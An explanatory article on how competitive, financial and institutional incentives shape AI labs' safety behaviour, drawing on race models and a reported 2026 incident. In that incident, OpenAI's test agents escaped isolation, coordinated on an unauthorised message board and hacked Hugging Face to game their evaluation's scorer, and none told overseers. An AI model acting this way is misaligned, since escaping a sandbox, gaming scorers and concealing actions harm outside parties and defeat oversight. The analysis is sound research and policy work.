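# How incentives inside and around AI labs shape their safety behaviour, and which policies can change them

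## AI labs, safety behaviour and the forces that act on it

An AI lab is a company that develops frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Within broad legal limits, each lab decides how much to spend on safety, how long to test a model and when to stop work that looks dangerous. People who study these companies disagree about what drives these decisions. Some point to the values of the executives and researchers who make them, and others to the competition, ownership, rules and law that would affect anyone in those jobs. The answer matters to governments that want safer labs, because it affects whether new rules would change what the labs do.

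### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its newest models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, meaning copies that take actions on a computer over many steps. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The agents found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says the immediate consequences were limited, but that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only about a week later (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Before it knew this, it contacted Hugging Face on 17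 July as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI then invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. Judging by the reasoning text that the models produce as they work, the agents' main aim at Hugging Face was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. In that text, they often described the attack as outside the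 assignment. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it responded. The investigation therefore provides a good deal of information about the agents but very little about OpenAI, which ran them.

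OpenAI is the main source on its own conduct. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledged that it ran these internal tests without the safeguards it uses for its public products. It left some of them off because filters that block hacking would hide how well a model can hack, which the tests were meant to measure. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which observes a model without blocking it. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold under the standing instructions and software that customers get with ChatGPT. Both results were obtained after the event, when OpenAI knew what to look for, so they probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. Still,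 much of the protection existed before July, and nobody had decided to extend it to these tests.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to one of the cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the run did not have to be stopped. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the affected system. It resumed the tests on 7 July because the leaders handling the response had not understood what the message board meant. According to the opening of a New York Times investigation, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models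 during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could ship on time.

Perhaps executives who cared more about the answer to those emails would have prevented the break-in. But anyone with that release date to meet might have sent the same reply, in which case the remedy is to change the rewards and rules around the job. Outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was careless or made under pressure without knowing the employees' reasoning, and Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI had published essentially none of it.

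### What an outsider can observe

Motives are hard to see, so it helps to study conduct. Safety behaviour is what a lab observably does to reduce the risk of serious harm: testing, safeguards, delay, disclosure, spending and heeding warnings. A chief executive's stated concern counts only when it changes at least one of these.

OpenAI's conduct over the summer provides an example of each. The cybersecurity evaluation was a safety test, run to decide what protections a model would need before release. OpenAI's safeguards were poor before the incident and improved afterwards, when it began to require monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that gives its more capable models access to tools. It also paused a form of training on the models it meant to release next, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI called the cost significant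 but gave no figure, so outsiders know that it spent money on safety but not how much. It disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, a day after making the connection, though Forlini points out that its later report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. It did not heed the warnings of May and June.

So a lab can be prompt about one kind of safety behaviour and negligent about another within the same month, and an overall grade would hide this. Some evidence also becomes public late. The public learned about the June alert because OpenAI chose to publish it, and about the two employees' emails because The New York Times reported on them in late September.

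An institutional incentive is a reward or penalty that falls on whoever holds a given position, whatever that person values. The release date in the executives' reply is one, if the Times has the story right, because a more cautious person in the same post would have had the same date to meet and the same people to disappoint. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that safety work is especially exposed to such incentives because organisations tend to see it as adding cost and delaying projects. Their examples come from older industries. They write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem of the 737 MAX-8, with fatal results.

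An externality is a cost of a lab's decision that falls on people outside the lab. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, yet it had to investigate an intrusion, replace stolen credentials and call the police. A lab that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing damage that others partly bear, even without any ill will.

A policy lever is a public measure that changes a lab's rewards, penalties, duties or available information. One example is a bill from members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Astral Codex Ten describes in *The Hugging Face Incident*. The bill would require developers such as OpenAI, regardless of what their executives believe, to report critical incidents, submit to audits and publish safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

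### Who decides, and who presses on them

Inside a lab, the chief executive and a few senior colleagues set budgets and release dates. The board can usually replace the chief executive, but it is removed from daily work and relies on what others tell it. A Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees OpenAI's safety practices. Safety teams often have less power than their names suggest. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who can weigh it against other concerns. Research and on-call staff rank lowest but see problems first, so they make many decisions by default. On 27 June, the decision to let the evaluation continue followed the advice of whoever was on call.

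Executives can also change who works on safety inside a lab. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other teams, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, and the two sides give different accounts of the circumstances in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

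Of the outside groups that put pressure on AI labs, rivals and customers act fastest. When Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on major benchmarks and ChatGPT began to lose active users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told employees to drop everything and improve ChatGPT, as Built In reported. Investors fund the next model and expect a return, and they have more influence when a company is preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was in August. Regulators and courts move more slowly. California sued OpenAI to force changes in its business practices four months after the Hugging Face hack (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Voters act indirectly, by electing the legislators who write the law and, in California, the attorney general who enforces it.

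Timing alone doesn't show that competitive pressure caused a particular failure. Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI race, linked OpenAI's decisions before the break-in to its having fallen behind Anthropic. The timing fits, but Obsolete gives no other evidence for the link, and a company in second place might also choose to compete on trust.

### Two comparisons

Asking whether people or structure matters more means asking which of two hypothetical changes would alter a lab's safety behaviour more. The first replaces the chief executive, board and safety staff but keeps the structure (the same owners, investors, rivals, internal rules and laws). The second keeps the people but changes the structure, for example through a new law or a different form of ownership.

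Write B(P, S) for some measurable piece of safety behaviour, such as the share of test runs under live monitoring, when people P work within structure S. With P′ for the new people and S′ for the new structure, the effect of replacing the people is

B(P′, S) − B(P, S),

and the effect of replacing the structure is

B(P, S′) − B(P, S).

Either difference can be made as large as one likes by choosing an extreme P′ or S′, such as rules that send directors to prison after every incident. The comparison is useful only if P′ is a group of people who might plausibly get the jobs and S′ is a set of rules that a legislature or a board might plausibly adopt. Changing both at once may also do more than the two separate effects added together. For example, the right to halt a training run achieves little if the staff would never use it, and even a brave safety researcher can do little without that right.

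On 27 June, a more anxious person on call might have stopped the evaluation, and a different executive might have added monitoring in response to the two employees' emails. The same people might also have acted differently under a different rule. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The staff on call in June had already traced their alert to real activity, so if it had been ranked as severe, the new rule would have left them little room to let the run continue. This is some evidence that structure affects safety behaviour. However, the people who wrote the rule had just lived through the break-in, and by then they may have been ready to stop a run without it.

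Another approach is to compare labs, since they employ different people. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models, too, had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Similar failures under different leaders may point to structure as the cause, but these labs also train their models in similar ways, and the technology may produce such behaviour under any management. A better test would compare how soon each lab noticed the problem and whether it stopped.

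Ignorance cannot explain everything either. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. This capability was foreseeable, but it is less clear that anyone should have foreseen hundreds of models carrying out the attack together.

Neither comparison can be made cleanly in practice, because people and structure shape each other. Labs select their staff. A researcher who finds the pace reckless may never apply, may resign or may lose the job, so those who remain tend to agree with the policy they carry out. The existing board draws up the shortlist for a new chief executive, often with the existing investors in mind, so even a new leader tends to keep much of the old outlook. People also shape the structure. Founders choose a company's legal form,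 its first directors and its early investors, so what later looks like structural pressure may indirectly reflect a founder's values. Labs also lobby over the laws that are supposed to constrain them.

There are too few labs to separate the effects of incentives and character statistically. The usable evidence comes from episodes when one changed while the other stayed roughly constant, such as a new law or a change of board, and from industries with longer histories of accidents. Both kinds of evidence need careful interpretation. For example, Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that the people who operate and manage a system are acting in good faith. This is a sensible rule for accident investigators, who learn more from it than from looking for culprits, but an analysis that assumes good faith cannot be evidence that character made no difference.

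Some people think competition and money determine how labs behave on safety. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, said after the break-in, in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally. Others think the decisions rest with the people inside the labs, and they can cite the social scientist Hannes Cools, whom Governance Intelligence quotes as saying: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." A third group wants binding public rules for every lab, arguing that no company can be relied on to restrain itself while its rivals press ahead. A fourth wants public rules to stay few and modest, arguing that officials know less than the labs do and that a bad rule can outlast the problem it was meant to solve. Some of these views are compatible, since a person may believe that competition drives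 the labs and still doubt that legislation would help.

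## The case that competition and money decide

Some people argue that competition and money decide how labs behave, even when their leaders care about safety. A careful lab might spend an extra three months testing a model and give a large share of its computing power to safety research, while its rivals do neither. The rivals would release first, win the customers, show investors faster growth and raise more money for the next model. After a few rounds, the careful lab would either copy its rivals or fall so far behind that its caution protected nobody. Its leaders can foresee this, so they may cut the tests before they lose any customers. They may also sincerely believe that the world is safer with their lab near the front.

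By September 2026, people inside the labs were describing their own position in similar terms. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved monitoring or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, but added that Anthropic was trying its best. This testimony fits the structural view, but it is also what one would expect from people who help run the race and would rather not be blamed for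 it.

A more rigorous test is to model the argument as a game and see whether teams that all fear a disaster would still cut back on safety, and by how much.

### The founding race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety takes away a unit of progress, and the team with the highest score wins.

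The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety, because the gaps in skill between teams are usually too wide to close that way.

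The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Start with the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. Against this, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

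se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

This holds when µ is smaller than en. Otherwise the teams take full precautions.

With five teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, each team chooses s = 2/5, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A team's expected payoff is one fifth of 0.4, or 0.08. If all five took full precautions, each would still win a fifth of the time, and the expected payoff would rise to 0.20. But a team that then cut its safety level by 0.01 would gain about 0.005 in expected payoff from winning more often and lose about 0.002 from the added risk. Every team therefore cuts its precautions, and all five end up worse off than if they had been able to trust one another.

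More rivals raise the risk because a team suffers from its own corner-cutting only when it wins. With more teams in the race, each one wins less often, so cutting corners does a team less expected harm but improves its chances by the same amount.

Knowledge changes the calculation too. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams cut the most. If everyone knows everything, what matters is the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must drop its own safety below s − Δ. That is not worth doing if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader settles at Δ/e. A leader with a comfortable gap can afford to be careful, and one that is neck and neck with a rival takes almost no precautions. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for e = 1 and µ = 2:

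| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

However, extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a large field is rarely one of the weak teams that take chances.

The 2013 model's result about knowledge depends on its assumption that a team with the slightest edge is certain to win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds luck to the model, so that a better score only makes victory more likely. Open knowledge of capabilities then often makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. It makes the race more dangerous only when small leads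 are close to decisive. The paper also allows the losers' systems to cause harm, which increases the danger because each team can then leave some of the safety work to the others.

Enmity affects the risk in both versions, which makes it hard to leave character out of the explanation. In the five-team example, when no team knows any team's capability, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, even though only the teams' feelings about one another have changed. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks such feelings drive the real race. He says Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI each sincerely believe that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI, and that each already has plenty of money.

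### Racing for a prize of negative value

In the 2013 model, the prize is worth winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, examines a race in which it may not be. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom" when AGI arrives but delays its arrival.

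One model isolates the effect of competition by holding the industry's total resources fixed and splitting them among more firms. Each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it comes.

They also find that once the market passes a critical size, the risk becomes so large that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, even for the winner. Firms still race because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

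Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first, that doom is a loss of 300 for every firm, and that the winner has a 40% chance of causing doom. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300, or −60. The expected value of losing to an equally careless rival is −0.4 × 300, or −120. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather win, because its expected loss is 60 instead of 120.

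More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because the firms spend part of the money on precautions. Once the number of firms exceeds the critical size, though, more resources make doom more likely. So a large funding round could be good or bad for safety, depending on how many well-funded rivals there are.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues offer this to explain why some executives warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and invest billions all at the same time. Anthropic's flotation papers look like an example, but they are weak evidence for the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told prospective investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose alarming risks in such documents partly to protect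 themselves from later lawsuits, and a firm can admit to a risk of disaster while still expecting the prize to be worth having on balance.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using different mathematics. It calls the conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can, despite expecting to lose by it, the "suicide region". Under these conditions, the threat of a large shared disaster does not deter firms, because holding back does not spare a firm from it.

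The models disagree about how the number of firms affects risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that adding a second competitor creates the danger, and that further competitors make everyone less reckless. In that model, the players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. This partly supports the structural view, because careful players end up behaving like careless ones. But it also means that replacing the most reckless person could change the whole industry's behaviour.

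The papers agree that having any rival is dangerous. Whether a fifth lab increases the danger depends on details that nobody has measured, such as whether it brings new resources or divides the existing ones.

### When competition makes firms wait

Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or later. If a system turns out to be unsafe, it harms society, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. Releasing now reveals whether the system is safe. A firm that waits can run private tests, which are not fully reliable, and watch what happens to its rival. The two systems are similar, as real ones are, so a firm can learn about its own system from a rival's accident.

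They begin with a single firm to see what goes wrong without competition. The firm releases at the best time for society only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its own profit. For example, if the firm pays for a quarter of the harm, consumers would have to gain three times its profit. If they gain less, the firm releases too early even though it has no competitors.

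Adding a second firm creates two further problems. The firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market, which tempts both to release too early. This can happen even when each would wait if it were sure the other would, which the three economists attribute to fear of missing out. The opposite problem arises when private tests are poor and the systems are very similar. Each firm then prefers to let the other discover what goes wrong, so both release later than would be best for the two together.

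In the model, for a given first-mover advantage, firms race to the bottom when their systems have a low probability of being unsafe and wait too long when that probability is higher. When it is very high, both firms hold back, as they would if they were coordinating. This may be reassuring about systems that everybody recognises as dangerous, but less so about a system that looks fairly safe and is not. The reassurance also depends on the model's assumption that an unsafe system can be withdrawn before it does further harm.

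Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily slow down. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed speed g. There is no risk until the leading firm's capability exceeds what society can handle safely. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

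The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if the firms raced. There are two cutoffs:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent restraint cannot last;
- above (1 − g)α, restraint can last, and racing regardless of what the other firm does cannot.

Between the cutoffs, either outcome is possible. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing.

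In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. Two equally advanced firms each earn 0.40 per unit of starting profit if both keep pace with safety for ever, and about 0.345 if both race for ever, so both prefer mutual restraint. But if a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will never slow down, it earns 0.3396 by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races to earn about 1.5% more.

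This middle range is a problem for the view that competition decides everything, because the same firms facing the same rewards can reach either outcome. The outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, and those expectations depend partly on who is in charge and what those leaders have said and done before. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The objection is that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so a player who counts only the head start overestimates the benefit of racing.

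Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its best AI model before releasing it, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowledge of rivals was dangerous, because the race happens only once and a team can use that knowledge only to decide how hard to push. Firms that compete repeatedly can use it to catch and punish cheating.

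### The money

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, gives outsiders an unusually good view of a lab's finances. A company must file this form before it sells shares to the American public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In the first half of 2026, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Its revenue growth had been enormous but slowed in the third quarter. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, adds that revenue had overtaken the cost of computing power.

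A company with that much in the bank can afford more safety researchers and longer tests, so the claim that labs lack the money for safety does not hold for Anthropic. But it may be unable to afford delay, because it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash, and must get most of that money from future customers or investors. Those commitments bind whoever runs the company. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow its development on its own.

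Investors across the industry are betting on speed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions and are under pressure to justify those prices by steadily releasing better models.

The pressure also reaches employees, since many own part of their company. In an interview with Sweet (2026), *Who’ll win AI race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman points out that a lab's position at the frontier affects its market value, which determines how many of its part-owners make millions or billions of dollars. A researcher who asks for a three-month delay may therefore be asking colleagues to risk their own wealth. The existence of this institutional incentive does not show how often it changes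 anyone's mind.

The evidence on testing time is thinner. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and the reported reply of OpenAI's executives to the two worried employees is another. Such stories reach the press because somebody inside was unhappy, so we can learn little from them about the typical release. If labs published how many days they spent testing each model, outsiders could test the structural view directly by checking whether that time shrinks after a rival's launch.

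### One prize or many

The race models work best when there is one enormous prize and whoever wins it keeps it. Furman doubts that the race has an end. He compares frontier models to cars whose top speed keeps rising, where a few buyers need the fastest one and everybody else can manage with something much slower. He also doesn't see the network effects that made Facebook so hard to leave. People had to be on Facebook because their friends were, but someone can use Claude while a friend uses ChatGPT, and switching between them is still fairly easy. If a lab can earn good money in second place, it loses much less by taking its time.

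But easy switching also means that customers may leave as soon as a rival's model is better, and OpenAI's "code red" shows how seriously a lab can take that threat. Furman also accepts that in cybersecurity and military espionage the second-best model may be useless. Choi and colleagues list several reasons why an early lead might last: users' corrections improve the model, personalised assistants become a nuisance to replace, and a lab with better AI can use it to develop the next version faster. The last reason is the most worrying. RAND, an American research institute, contrasts two views of AGI: that rivals will copy and catch up with any leader, as they have with past technologies, and that AGI may be different enough for a leader to stay ahead permanently. Nobody knows which view is right, but if the people running the labs believe the second, that may be enough to shape how the labs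 behave.

The distance to the prize matters too. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates firms that copy whichever strategy earns the most. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some start out safe and then do whatever their rival did last. This third strategy sustains a good deal of safe behaviour when the prize is far away, even if unsafe work is hard to detect. If the prize is close, the unsafe firm takes it before anyone can retaliate.

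In this model, the race becomes dangerous when AGI is close enough. Suppose that skipping safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast. The firms as a group would do better to develop safely if the resulting risk of disaster is above 33%, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only if the risk is above 78%. Between those figures, the firms drift into a race that leaves them all worse off. A lab that announces that AGI is imminent may therefore make its rivals less careful, even if the announcement is false. In September 2026, leaders at OpenAI were openly talking about AGI's arrival.

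### Whether safety costs speed

In the 2013 model, a team loses a unit of progress for every unit of safety. Real precautions vary a great deal in how much they slow a team down, and lacking them can slow it down too. OpenAI paused part of its training after the break-in, and it probably lost far more time than it would have by running its own monitoring system on the cybersecurity tests.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a lab divides its computers among research that makes models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. A lab can also expand its safety research, then, by using computers that would have served customers, without cutting capability research. In Gan's simulations, this reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with, provided that the lab does most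 of the extra safety work early. Policies that also cut capability research lower the chance by at most one more percentage point.

Gan's figures come from a model with assumed values, in which a regulator limits how much service customers lose. Safety need not slow a lab's research, but a lab that turned customers away on its own initiative would lose them to its rivals, along with the revenue that pays for its computers. Managers also know that an extra test will delay this quarter's schedule, whereas the accident it prevents might never have happened, or might have happened to somebody else.

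### Whether customers reward safety

Businesses do not want software that leaks their data or deletes their files, so a lab can make money by preventing such failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead labs to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident, because work that makes a model safer is often hard to separate from work that makes it a better product. Buyers may also avoid a lab that seems careless. Mills reports that some buyers see models with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a safer choice than the leading labs' models.

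Customers, however, pay for the safety they can notice. A buyer can tell whether a model follows instructions reliably, but not whether the lab properly monitors its unreleased models. OpenAI's tests harmed Hugging Face as an outsider, not as a customer. The same paper finds that labs neglect the research needed to understand and prevent rare disasters that fall mostly on outsiders. The gap before July between OpenAI's safeguards on its public products and on its internal tests partly fits this pattern.

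Anthropic has tried harder than most labs to make safety a selling point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the company's original hope of a "race to the top", in which labs would compete on safety and a careful lab could still succeed commercially. The company's finances suggest that the hope of commercial success was realistic. But Amodei now thinks that investing in preventing harm is no longer enough, and that labs must also slow the rate at which their models improve. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down together.

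## The case that the people inside decide

Two labs under the same commercial pressure can still build their models differently, and some people think those differences matter most. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

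Staff have power over these choices because they are hard to replace. Few researchers know how to train a frontier model, several labs want each of them, and a lab that loses a good team may lose months. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he got his job back. This showed how much power the staff had, but they used it to restore a chief executive, not to change how the company tested its models.

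Founders have power because they choose the first employees, the research programme and the kinds of business the company will refuse. Anthropic exists because a group of people quit OpenAI in 2021 to run a lab their own way. Their departure also gave OpenAI another competitor, and in the 2013 race model, adding a competitor usually makes every team less careful.

Rules also leave much to judgement. Under OpenAI's new rule on pausing runs after the most severe alerts, someone still has to decide which alerts qualify. If rules always leave decisions like this open, it matters who makes them.

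### The race to the top

Amodei expects the race to the top to spread careful practices in several ways. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that its rivals can adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. It also competes for staff, and when recruits choose it because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen a similar effect with customers and the press.

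This is a founder's testimony about his own company, and a rival can show interest in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism is plausible, though, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows how far it might reach. Suppose 50 of the 200 researchers a rival lab hires each year would want an extra $1 million each to work somewhere without a certain safety practice. Adopting the practice would then save the lab $50 million a year, which would justify an outside audit that costs $10 million but not a three-month delay that costs $1 billion in lost sales. Recruitment can therefore spread cheap precautions much more easily than expensive ones, unless customers or regulators add to the reward.

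There is some evidence for this argument. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a set of rules stating which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. However, the British government had also asked the labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them to do so.

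A more recent case unfolded faster. On 12 September 2026, Amodei announced Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access. Altman publicly made the same commitment for OpenAI that day, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed. By November Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. Altman's quick answer looks like an example of the race to the top, but OpenAI had its own reasons to make the promise. It had let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier and needed to regain public trust. In October the three researchers were still urging OpenAI to keep its promise.

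Altman and Elon Musk also said they agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A chief executive gives up almost nothing by agreeing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its leader asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic was also boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A general slowdown may suit the company in front, so the proposal alone cannot show whether Amodei's values or Anthropic's interests produced it. Choices that require a real sacrifice are better evidence. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and each such case that outsiders can check would strengthen his argument.

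Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy. A leading lab does more to raise other labs' standards, but it also speeds up the whole field. The benefit of Anthropic's good example therefore has to exceed the harm from that acceleration.

### Exit terms, open letters and petitions

For years, contracts kept many former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises, except where the promises were mutual. The company changed its conduct because a few former employees risked a great deal of money and a journalist obtained the documents.

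In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Six of them signed anonymously, as The Hill reported. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, and that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. Engadget listed what they wanted from the labs:

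- no retaliation against employees who voice safety concerns;
- an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators;
- a culture of open criticism;
- no agreements that stop employees from speaking about risks.

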